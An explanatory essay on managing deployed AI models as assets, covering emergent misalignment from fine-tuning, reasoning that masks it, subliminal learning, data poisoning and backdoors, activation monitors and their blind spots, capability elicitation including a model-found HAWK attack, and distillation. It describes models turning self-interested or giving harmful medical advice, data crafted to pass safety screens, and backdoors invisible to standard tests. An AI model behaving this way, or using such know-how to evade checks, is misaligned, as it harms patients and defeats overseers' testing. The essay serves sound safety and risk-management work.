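| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, a model whose training data was three-quarters harmful looked the same as one trained on correct advice, with a 1.2-point change that is well within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30.4 points lower on the same questions. When all of the training data was harmful, the drift appeared in both modes but was more than three times as large with reasoning off.

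An average over many traits would have hidden even that effect. In a preliminary run with reasoning on, the fully harmful version's overall score across seven traits fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while its score for self-interest fell by about 18 points.

### What happens when an operator turns reasoning off

The training in this experiment changed the model's weights and left it with a disposition to grab resources or give bad medical advice. When the model reasoned before answering, the reasoning mostly kept this disposition out of its answers but did not remove it.

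A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift. At a dose of 75 percent, the drift in self-interest was 20.9 points without reasoning and 4.7 points after 256 tokens of it, about a paragraph or two. Kaplan had usually cut the model off before it finished reasoning. Even 256 tokens of repeated dots seemed to hide some of the drift, though much less than real reasoning, and that result is shaky.

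MacDiarmid and colleagues found a model that often reached a bad conclusion in its reasoning and then wrote a good answer. Kaplan looked for this pattern and found it in fewer than 2 percent of replies, with bad behavior about as common in the reasoning as in the answers.

Kaplan offers three explanations, and more than one may be right. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Reasoning may also bring back the effects of the developer's original safety training. Finally, reasoning raised the scores of every version of the model, which left less room for differences near the top of the scale, although this could hardly explain a gap of 30 points. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation, but nobody seems to have done it yet.

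Suppose the hospital's team tests its fine-tuned assistant with reasoning on, approves it, and turns reasoning off three months later because replies are slow and expensive. The weights and system prompt stay the same, and so does the register drawn up for the patient-message assistant, because it doesn't list the reasoning setting. But if the assistant behaved like Kaplan's 75 percent model, turning reasoning off would raise its rate of harmful answers to medical questions from 2 percent to 42 percent.

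The hospital might not be the one to make the switch, as Huang's trials with a pinned version of Claude showed. A baseline should therefore record whether the model reasons and for how long, and the tests should cover the model both with and without reasoning. A pass in one mode is no evidence about the other, so a deployer who rents a model may have to request the second mode to test it.

The study was limited to two small open models, mostly one topic, and one size of training set, with a single training run at most doses. Some of the comparisons with reasoning on were run on different servers, which by itself shifted scores by up to 3 points. Kaplan threw out replies in which the model ran out of tokens while reasoning and asked again, which probably hid some of the drift. Two AI judges rated the questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like test questions, although the models' answers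 drifted no less on the ones that looked most like tests. It is unknown whether reasoning hides as much in a large commercial model. Nobody would knowingly train a medical assistant on data that was three-quarters harmful, so the figures show what can happen to a model but are a poor guide to what will happen at a typical hospital.

### How common the side effects are

Other results are more reassuring. Dickson (2025), as reported by Kaplan, fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code. They gave misaligned answers only 0.68 percent of the time, compared with 0.07 percent for the same models without that training. Asking for answers in a structured data format doubled the rate, but it was still far below the 20 percent that Betley and colleagues found for GPT-4o.

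Rates this low are hard to measure. Kaplan calculated that reliably telling 0.4 percent from 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Betley and colleagues' evaluation has only eight questions, and repeating them thousands of times doesn't produce thousands of independent tests. Dickson's tenfold difference, pooled across nine models, is probably real, but a similar difference found in one model after one change might not be.

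Whether bad training data misaligns a model depends on both the model and the data. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on insecure code had little effect on Qwen 2.5 models, but in a later study bad medical advice misaligned the 7-billion-parameter version. Number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil misaligned GPT-4o but had almost no effect on four smaller models. So a model that was unaffected by one kind of bad data in someone else's experiment may still be misaligned by another kind.

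The proportion of bad examples also matters. Betley and colleagues report that Wang's team saw emergent misalignment only when at least 75 percent of the programming examples were insecure. In Kaplan's experiment, the drift at 25 percent was too small to distinguish from zero, even with reasoning off. A hospital whose 1,000 training replies include a dozen bad ones has little reason to fear that its assistant will become broadly misaligned.

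Training on correct advice also had a small effect on the traits Kaplan was mainly studying, and it didn't make either model more self-interested. It did seem to weaken refusals, much as Qi and colleagues found in 2023. After training on correct medical advice, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with reasoning off. These are rough estimates because Kaplan hadn't planned the comparisons and used only 35 requests.

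For an ordinary organization with decent data, the likely side effect of fine-tuning is a model that refuses less often. Emergent misalignment seems to be rarer and to arise mainly when most of the training data is bad in some consistent way. That could happen to a hospital by accident if it trained an assistant on ten years of replies that followed a dosing guideline doctors have since withdrawn.

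### Training data that looks harmless

A careful owner would read the training data before fine-tuning. This catches many problems, but researchers have found several ways that data can pass inspection and still cause unwanted changes in a model.

One example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the setup. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the lists, which never mentioned cats and would have given a reader no sign of the preference. When asked about its favorite animal, the student sometimes answered with something like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model.

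At first the effect seemed to require the student and teacher to start as the same model. If so, an organization could avoid it by taking its training data from an unrelated model. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that, before chat training, a trait could pass between models that differed in starting weights, training text, size and even design. The two papers also differ on the cause. The first attributes the effect to LoRA, as its title indicates, while the second reports that it occurs without LoRA.

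Suppose the hospital's team uses distillation: it has a large rented model write 10,000 sample drafts, then trains a small model on them that it can run on its own servers. Even if the nurses approved every draft, the small model might still pick up a tendency of the large one that appears in none of them. Nobody has shown how often this happens with ordinary office data, and the transfer of a harmless preference for cats doesn't show that a preference for risky doses would transfer too.

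Two studies from autumn 2026 concern deliberately prepared training data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues, in work from Anthropic, had Claude try to write data that would misalign a small research model while passing a safety screen, and it succeeded given enough attempts. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that a set of poisoned examples can have little effect when a model trains on it alone, but create a backdoor once somebody adds clean examples of the same kind. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

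Clarke and colleagues suggest that when every example of a task contains the trigger, the training data doesn't show whether the bad behavior goes with the task or the trigger, and the model learns to associate it mostly with the task. If the data also includes clean examples of the same task without the trigger, the model associates the bad behavior with the trigger instead and behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

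IT departments usually approve components one at a time, but that method can fail here. The hospital could buy one batch of training examples from a contractor, train a trial model on it, and find nothing wrong. It could do the same with a second batch that really is clean. Training on both together could still produce a model that misbehaves when the trigger appears, and the usual tests would miss it unless they included the trigger. Both studies used small models and deliberate tampering, so the result matters most to organizations that train on data from people they have no reason to trust.

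### Repairs, and why they may not last

The damage is often easy to reverse, or appears to be. A few refusals repaired the models that Guo and colleagues had broken, and Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred good examples restored an emergently misaligned model. Developers have also tried mixing good examples into the training from the start. In another approach, they add an instruction during training that openly asks for the bad behavior, so that the model links the behavior to the instruction and doesn't show it when the instruction is absent.

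According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, these methods all suppress emergent misalignment on the standard questions, but it comes back when a prompt resembles the original bad training. Similarly, Betley and colleagues had already found that asking for an answer formatted like computer code raised the rate of misaligned answers, even in models that had seemed unaffected. A repair may therefore only hide the misalignment, so the hospital should retest a repaired model with messages as similar as possible to the data that caused the trouble, as well as with its usual set.

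### Looking for the change inside the model

Tests can miss changes, so some researchers look for them in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and sycophancy.

For each trait, they gave a model five instructions to show it and five to do the opposite, with 30 questions for each instruction. They recorded the activations at one layer and averaged them for each side. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction d that stands for the trait. During fine-tuning they stopped every ten steps, ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, and averaged the activations again to get h. The reading for a trait is the distance that the average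 has moved along its direction since the start:

change in trait = (h now − h at the start) · d

A second program, which had learned from earlier fine-tuning runs, turned the seven readings into a prediction of how often the model would misbehave.

The researchers tested the monitor on four open models and three kinds of training data that were new to it. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning more than 6 percent of the model's answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 and raised 5 false alarms among the rest. Tracking training loss, the usual way to follow a training run, missed 102.

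They also checked that the monitor wasn't merely detecting that a model had been trained. They trained each model once on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports and once on safe answers to the same questions. On Llama, the safe training moved the readings 72 percent as far as the dangerous training did. But the pattern across the seven traits was different, and the monitor raised false alarms at only 0.9 percent of the safe checkpoints.

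Kaplan ran the same readings on the medical models. At a 75 percent dose of harmful content, Qwen's power-seeking reading had shifted 71 percent as far as it did at full contamination, while its answers with reasoning on had hardly changed. But training on correct advice alone also shifted that reading, by about twice as much as the harmful content added. An owner who saw a large shift would therefore know that the model had changed, but would need a matched training run on harmless data to tell whether the change was bad.

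The monitor cannot be relied on for early warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it went off before the behavior crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. It also has to be calibrated to the model. On a larger Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint without adjustment and 16.4 percent after recalibration. It failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and nobody has tested it on deliberately hidden backdoors.

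The larger obstacle for most organizations is access, because reading activations requires the weights and control of the software that runs them. The provider has both, and so does an organization that runs an open model on its own machines. A customer who fine-tunes a rented model uploads examples and gets back a new model name to send requests to, but never sees the weights. Outside evaluators of closed models generally lack this access too. Even a hospital with its own model would need to calibrate the monitor first. Nghiem and colleagues used 12 training runs per model for this, most of them on harmful data, and few hospitals would want to do that.

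A hospital that rents its model can still run behavioral tests, including Kaplan's procedure. It would run the old and new versions twice each on the same questions, with reasoning on and off, and report each kind of behavior separately, along with the smallest change the test could have detected. The questions have to cover much more than the behavior the fine-tuning targeted. For example, a team that wanted shorter replies would need to retest refusals, dose advice, emergencies and all tool use.

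The digital team could also leave the weights alone and first try to get shorter drafts by adding "keep replies under 100 words" to the system prompt. It would still have to rerun its tests, but if the drafts got worse, it could delete the instruction. When Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the context of the unmodified Qwen, with reasoning on, the model's self-interest score didn't measurably change and it gave no harmful medical answers, though it more often ran out of tokens before answering. However, Nghiem and colleagues mention newer work in which bad examples in a prompt did produce broad misalignment.

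## Abilities discovered after a model is built

The fifth premise of the asset view is that an organization knows what a model can do when it lists the model as an asset. A hospital needs this knowledge even if it never fine-tunes its model. The vendor's manual for the hospital's records database lists nearly everything the database can do, because engineers wrote each function on purpose. Developers don't write a language model's abilities one by one, so after training they have to find out what it has learned.

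Researchers use the word "emergent" for two quite different surprises. Some abilities seem to appear abruptly as developers build larger models, so tests of a small model give no hint of what a bigger one will do. Other abilities are already present in a finished model, but nobody notices them until someone writes a better prompt, adds a tool or pays for more computing time. An abrupt jump is a risk when the hospital upgrades. A hidden ability can turn up in a model that the hospital approved months ago and hasn't touched since. (Emergent misalignment shares the word but concerns what a model tends to do.)

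### Sudden jumps in larger models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models' performance. In arithmetic, a prominent example, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost no long sums right, while the largest version got many right.

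A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argued that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets credit for a 20-step task only if every step is right. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p²⁰.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task | Average number of wrong steps |
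|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

As accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95 on a 20-step task, the average number of wrong steps falls steadily from four to one, but the success rate on the whole task rises thirtyfold. Small tests make this improvement look even more sudden. A model with a true success rate of 1.2 percent has a 56 percent chance of failing all 50 questions on a test, in which case a researcher would record its ability as zero.

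Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 arithmetic by counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers, and the jump became a smooth improvement. When they added more test questions, even the small models did better than chance under the original scoring. Of the abilities that other researchers had labeled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

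This explains many of the jumps, but it's less comforting to a user than it sounds. A dose calculation with one wrong step in 20 is usually a wrong dose, so the hospital cares about the all-or-nothing score. The smooth curve would help the hospital forecast that score only if someone had already thought of the task, broken it into steps and measured those steps on earlier models. The steps aren't really independent either, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the work had fully explained away emergence, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, still describes some improvements as abrupt and hard to predict.

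### How well forecasts have done

Forecasters have predicted general ability better than particular skills. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models that reason before answering, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. All thirteen models that held the record between then and June 2026 scored within about 2 points of a straight line, partly because Epoch fitted the line to those same models.

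The months after June are a fairer test. Epoch's trend line reached 168.0 on November 12, with a 90 percent interval from 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released three days earlier, scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this is above the trend but only one data point. Epoch had also just changed its scoring method, which moved scores by about a point on average, so it's unclear whether Fable 5.2 fell just inside or just outside the interval.

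The trend has also changed before. According to Epoch AI, the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. Models that don't reason had been improving by about 6 points a year. Extending that trend to November 2026 gives a score of about 146, 28 points too low.

Even with a perfect forecast of the index, the hospital would still have to guess at a model's specific abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that when OpenAI's model took first place on the index, it set a record in mathematics but trailed an Anthropic model in software engineering. Scores on single tests can also move much faster than the index. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored below 10 percent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, according to The Decoder. Claude Fable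 5, released in June 2026, scored nearly 90 percent, while its index score was within a point of the trend line. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent for OpenAI's model on a second version of the test.

One possible reason is that improvements at each step compound over a 20-step task. If success at each step rises from 88 to 99 percent, success at the whole task rises from 8 to 82 percent.

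In six months, the best models also went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But when Epoch gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*). A hospital that sees a score of 174 in a provider's announcement can expect a generally more capable model, but it can't tell from the score whether the model has become good at noticing what a patient's message implies but doesn't state.

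### Why a failed attempt proves little

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Testers rewrite the instructions, add worked examples, supply tools such as a calculator or a program that runs code, let the model reason for longer, or take many attempts and keep the best. They may set several copies of the model to work together. In terms of the earlier formula, a disposition is an average over the contexts a model actually meets. A capability is closer to a maximum over all the settings and contexts that people could devise:

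capability at a task ≈ max over s, c of P(success | w, s, c)

Nobody can test a model in every context, so a test sets only a lower limit on what the model can do. One success proves that the model can do the task at least sometimes, but a model that fails might still succeed with a different prompt, different tools or more time.

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at a task and the model fails every time. If its true success rate were 3 percent, this would still happen about 5 percent of the time, so the tester can't confidently rule out a rate that high. At 3 percent, someone else who makes 100 attempts has about a 95 percent chance of at least one success. That person needs a way to recognize the right answer, which is easy for a working computer attack and harder for medical advice. The tester's calculation also applies only to the prompt the tester used, and a better prompt could have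 a much higher success rate.

Careful testers therefore qualify the failures they report. Epoch had GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, attack web browsers on isolated computers. The model broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each but failed to break into Chrome. Bogaart and colleagues add that better prompting or a stronger model could change the Chrome result.

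A model may also score low because it refuses to answer. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's safeguards sometimes blocked Fable 5 from answering outside testers' questions. The testers could count a blocked question as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. In tests by the company Artificial Analysis, the older model took over on about 8 percent of tasks. Neither method measures what Fable 5 could do without the safeguards.

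### The attack on HAWK

In the clearest recent case of an ability discovered after launch, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on a digital signature scheme called HAWK. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage fees. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no working system at risk.

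The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel with mathematical software and published papers. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another investigated it and made it work. If Anthropic had run only the first copy, it might have concluded that the model couldn't do this.

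Anthropic nearly drew that conclusion in a second project. Another researcher asked the model to improve on the best known attack against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data. The early runs ended with messages that the task was hopeless, one of which described AES as "the most-studied block cipher in existence". The researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its own working instructions to look for new ideas. After about a week, a few more prompts and a billion tokens of output, it had produced an attack at least 200 times faster than the previous best, though still far too slow to use in practice.

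Those nudges amounted to telling the model to stop looking for easy results and not to change the subject, and they contained no cryptography. Anthropic doesn't mention any extra training for either project, so context and computing time seem to explain the difference between "impossible" and a new result.

Confirming a new ability can take longer than eliciting it. The HAWK attack was fairly easy to check because a computer can run it from start to finish. But two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the model's AES result was right. Until then, Anthropic had a long, plausible argument from the model but no demonstrated ability.

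### What the inventory could have recorded

By the day of launch, Anthropic had shown that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost any software, including encryption libraries. The flaws in those libraries were programmers' mistakes in using the algorithms. A company that copied Anthropic's launch claims into its register would have recorded nothing about whether the model could find weaknesses in the mathematics of an algorithm, which is a different ability.

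| Possible entry at launch | How it would have held up |
|---|---|
| "Finds flaws in software, including encryption libraries" | Correct, but omits flaws in the algorithms themselves |
| "Cannot find flaws in encryption algorithms" | Wrong, although a few quick trials would have supported it |
| "May have abilities that nobody has discovered" | Correct, and equally true of every other model |
| "No flaw found in these algorithms after 20 runs with these tools and a budget of $5,000" | Still correct after the discovery, if the company had really made those runs |

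The last entry is the most useful because it records how much effort went into looking for abilities. A reader who sees a budget of $5,000 can ask what an attacker with $100,000 might find.

A well-informed risk manager might have guessed more, because models were already solving open problems in mathematics, and cryptography is partly mathematics. But there was no ready-made public test for the skill when Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, came out on July 20, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the test's developers, who hope it will help people track "if (or when)" AI code-breaking becomes a serious factor.

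Better models and better elicitation may both have contributed to this result. Anthropic writes that language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier. But it doesn't report giving an older model the same tools, encouragement and 60 hours, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

The hospital has an easier task, because it only needs to know what its assistant can do, which is less than what the model can do. The assistant writes one short draft at a time. It can search the record and the calendar but can't run code, and the digital team can cap the tokens it uses on each message. With these limits, nobody could use the patient inbox to get 60 hours of cryptography work from it. The hospital can list the limits with some confidence without knowing everything the model has learned. It should also cap spending on its account with the provider, since an employee with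 the password could use the same model for something else.

Limiting a model's tools and time doesn't restrict abilities that need neither. Suppose the model can infer from a patient's phrasing and a pattern of canceled appointments that the patient is pregnant. It could do this within a single draft, and might congratulate someone who hasn't told their family. Testing whether replies about parking are accurate wouldn't reveal this ability. The hospital would discover it only if someone thought to test for it or a patient complained.

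### Servers have hidden properties too

A defender of the asset view can reply that ordinary software is full of surprises too. For example, on October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Together, the flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that, in OpenAI's view, AI had found the problem before attackers did.

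*Check Your PHP Version* (David, 2026), drawing on an account from the PHP Foundation, reports that a developer saw the first signs of a flaw in PHP in 2024, but the fix stalled for months and nobody established how serious the flaw was until AI-assisted research in August 2026. The flaw let strangers run code, which no register had listed as a property of PHP. For two years, a few people knew about the bug but not what an attacker could do with it. A company is in a similar position if it knows its model can find bugs in encryption software but doesn't know whether the model can do more.

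The reply succeeds against the strict form of the fifth premise, because hospitals can list their web servers without knowing every hidden property of them. Those lists helped in October. The US cybersecurity agency urged organizations to take stock of their PHP systems and patch them at once, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (2026). Time was short, because Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix, and how to tell that it had worked. A hospital with a good register could have found out in minutes whether it ran PHP.

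### What can be done after the discovery

Programmers can usually trace a known software flaw to particular lines of code and rewrite them. The PHP developers did this for four supported versions, and everyone who installed the right version got the same repair. The hospital could check version numbers to see which servers still needed it. Engineers can also prove mathematically that some programs are free of a whole class of error.

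A patch doesn't always solve the problem permanently. In November, researchers reported another PHP flaw that reopened the same route of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). But this was again a specific fault, which could occur when something interrupted the overwriting of a user's session data, so programmers knew where to look.

Nobody can find the specific weights that enable the attack on HAWK. The attack drew on reading research papers, reasoning about mathematics, writing programs and checking results, and Anthropic's customers pay for all of these. Even if a developer could find the weights involved, removing them would probably damage the model's ordinary work. Unlike the PHP flaw, which everybody wants gone, the ability is also useful to cryptographers, who want a model that can break a new standard they are testing.

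Developers have other options. They can train the model to refuse such requests, but the training may have side effects, and the ability may remain available to anyone who rewords the request. They can screen requests with a separate program, which leaves the model unchanged but may also block legitimate researchers. They can limit who gets access, or leave some material out of the next model's training data. The first three measures work best while the provider holds the only copy of the model. If a developer has published the weights, as with GLM 5.3, people who have already downloaded them can ignore any later safeguard, much as a server's owner can ignore a patch. But ignoring a patch mostly endangers the owner's own systems and data, while keeping a capable model without safeguards may endanger everyone else.

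For the same reason, the remedy may have nothing to do with the model. HAWK's designers could have restored its strength by doubling its key size, but that would have removed much of its appeal. A hospital can't prevent other people's models from finding weaknesses in encryption, but it can record which encryption method each of its systems uses, so staff know what to replace when someone announces a flaw.

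## Who owns a model's behavior

Every register entry names an owner. The entry for the hospital's assistant names the head of patient services, who can have the system prompt rewritten, decide which nurses receive drafts, and switch the assistant off. They can't inspect the model's weights, keep the model running after the provider retires it, or stop another hospital from renting the same model. The asset view's sixth premise is that one party owns the behavior. Whether that is true here depends on which of these powers count as ownership.

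### Six rights and four parties

Lawyers have long divided ownership into separate rights. A well-known list of eleven standard features of ownership comes from a 1961 essay by Tony Honoré, an Oxford professor internationally known for his work on the subject (Hodgson, 2012, *Editorial introduction to ‘Ownership’ by A. M. Honoré (1961)*). An owner may possess a thing, which includes keeping other people out, and may use it and decide who else may use it and how. An owner may also sell it, give it away or destroy it, and ownership doesn't expire on a date set by someone else. The list also includes burdens, such as a duty not to use the thing to harm others.

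Someone who owns a car outright has all of these rights, while someone who leases one can drive it but can't sell or scrap it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* explains that philosophers disagree about which rights are essential to property, but the hospital can ask who holds each right over its assistant without settling that question.

Suppose a contractor has fine-tuned the rented model on the nurses' best replies, using the provider's own fine-tuning service. A typical set of contracts might divide six of the rights like this:

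| Right | Provider | Hospital (deployer) | Contractor (fine-tuner) | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possess | The weights, including the fine-tuned ones | The system prompt | The training examples, if the hospital lets it keep them | Nothing, unless a court orders disclosure |
| Use | For any customer | For its own patients, within the provider's terms | Only for this job | As a customer |
| Manage | Training, serving software, retirement date | Instructions, tools, review by nurses | Choice of examples | Laws on what the assistant may do |
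| Exclude | Can close an account | Can lock out its own staff, but not other hospitals | Very little | Can bar groups of customers |
| Transfer | Can sell or license the weights | Can pass on the prompt, but not the model | Can sell its methods | Can block a sale |
| Destroy | Can delete the weights | Can switch off the assistant | Can delete its examples | Can order a withdrawal |

All four parties have some share in management, the right that matters most to the sixth premise. The table's entries concern different objects: a file of weights, a prompt, a set of examples, and access to a service. None of the parties has a right to the behavior itself, because it comes from all these objects together with the patient's message.

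### Closer to a machine or to a skill

Accountants need a yes-or-no answer to this question, because an item either goes on an organization's balance sheet or stays off it. Under IAS 38, the international accounting standard for intangible assets, an asset is a resource that an organization controls as a result of past events and expects to benefit from. Control means having the power to obtain those benefits and to restrict others' access to them.

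Under the standard, staff skills usually don't qualify as an asset. A hospital might spend $50,000 teaching its nurses to write clearer replies, and might reasonably expect most of them to stay, but it normally can't record their skill as an asset because a nurse can resign and take the training to another employer. The rare exception is a skill that legal rights protect. A scanner qualifies much more easily because the hospital can keep others from using it.

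A model's behavior has something in common with both infrastructure and an employee's behavior. The model can't resign or ask for a raise, and whoever holds the weights can run a thousand copies of it, whereas an employer can't copy a good nurse. But people learn how the model behaves from its work, as they do with a nurse, and a competitor who studies enough of that work can learn from it.

Which comparison fits better depends on who has the weights. The provider can charge for access and keep the file secret, so it controls the model much as an owner controls a machine. (Whether it can put the model on its balance sheet also depends on rules about development costs.) The hospital is more like a nursing agency's client. It may get an excellent nurse one day, but the agency decides whom to send the next.

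Accountants have already dealt with a case close to the hospital's. In 2019 the IFRS Interpretations Committee, which clarifies how to apply the international standards, concluded that customers who pay only for access to a supplier's software over the internet receive a service, not a software asset. In 2021 it added that money spent on configuring or customizing such software often doesn't create an asset for the customer either, because the supplier still controls the software. Paying to fine-tune a rented model looks much the same. The hospital gets better drafts, but the new weights stay on the provider's computers, so the expense resembles the $50,000 for training nurses.

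### Published weights

A provider can also give up the power to exclude others from using its model. The Chinese company Moonshot launched its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4. Anyone who downloaded them can run, fine-tune and copy the model, or delete their own copy. Moonshot can remove the file from its page or release a better version, but it can't recall the copies other people have saved.

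Moonshot therefore had to deal with misuse before the release. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the increase. A determined user may also be able to restore some of the lost skill by fine-tuning the model on similar material. A license can forbid this, but to enforce that, Moonshot would have to find out who had done it.

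This is mostly good for the hospital. With a downloaded model, it has the rights to possess, use, manage and destroy its copy, and no provider can retire that copy. It has no right to exclude others from the original model, but it has little need for that right because it isn't selling replies to patients. It should still keep its fine-tuned weights private, because language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, and the fine-tuning data would include patients' messages.

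### Copying behavior without the weights

A provider that keeps its weights secret can still lose control of the behavior through distillation. After collecting the original model's answers, the copier adjusts the weights w′ of its own model to make those answers more probable, by reducing the average of

−log p(y | w′, s′, c)

over all the saved pairs of prompt c and answer y, where s′ is the copier's own settings. Given enough answers, this average is lowest when the new model assigns the same probabilities as the original did on those prompts. The copier doesn't need a huge budget: at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $10,000. The copy is reliable only for the kinds of prompts the copier sent, so a company that collected answers about programming would learn little about how the original handles a frightened patient.

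On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot among them, so the company that released its own model's weights is accused of copying other companies' models. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) reports that in July talks, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

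The Chinese defense is correct about the technique. Developers everywhere use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, and the practice isn't itself illegal. The American complaint is about permission, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using a model's answers to build a competitor. It is unclear how much the copying has helped. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

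American providers must rely on those terms because other legal protection is limited. US copyright law requires a human author, so a provider would struggle to claim its model's answers as its own writing. Trade-secret law protects the weights from theft, but it generally lets people work out a secret by studying a product they obtained fairly. A contract binds only the parties to it, and a company that buys access through a reseller abroad may be hard to identify, let alone sue. In practice, the provider's right to exclude copiers depends largely on whether it can spot and close suspicious accounts. This makes a model's behavior much closer to a nurse's skill, which a trainee can pick up by watching, than to a scanner, which nobody can duplicate by collecting enough scans.

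### Who can change a model after delivery

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is about the right to manage. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security customers, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth relied on two laws, so two courts heard the case.

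The government's original argument was technical. A four-page memo from Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior in the middle of a military operation. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on August 27, found nothing in the government's record to explain how. Anthropic had submitted evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once it is running on the department's systems. It can't see the department's prompts either. The running model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can update it only by training a new model to replace it. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. The ban on the two uses existed only in the contract, because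 Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

By that stage the government had backed away from the claim about access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining objection was that it didn't trust Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the law in question, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system.

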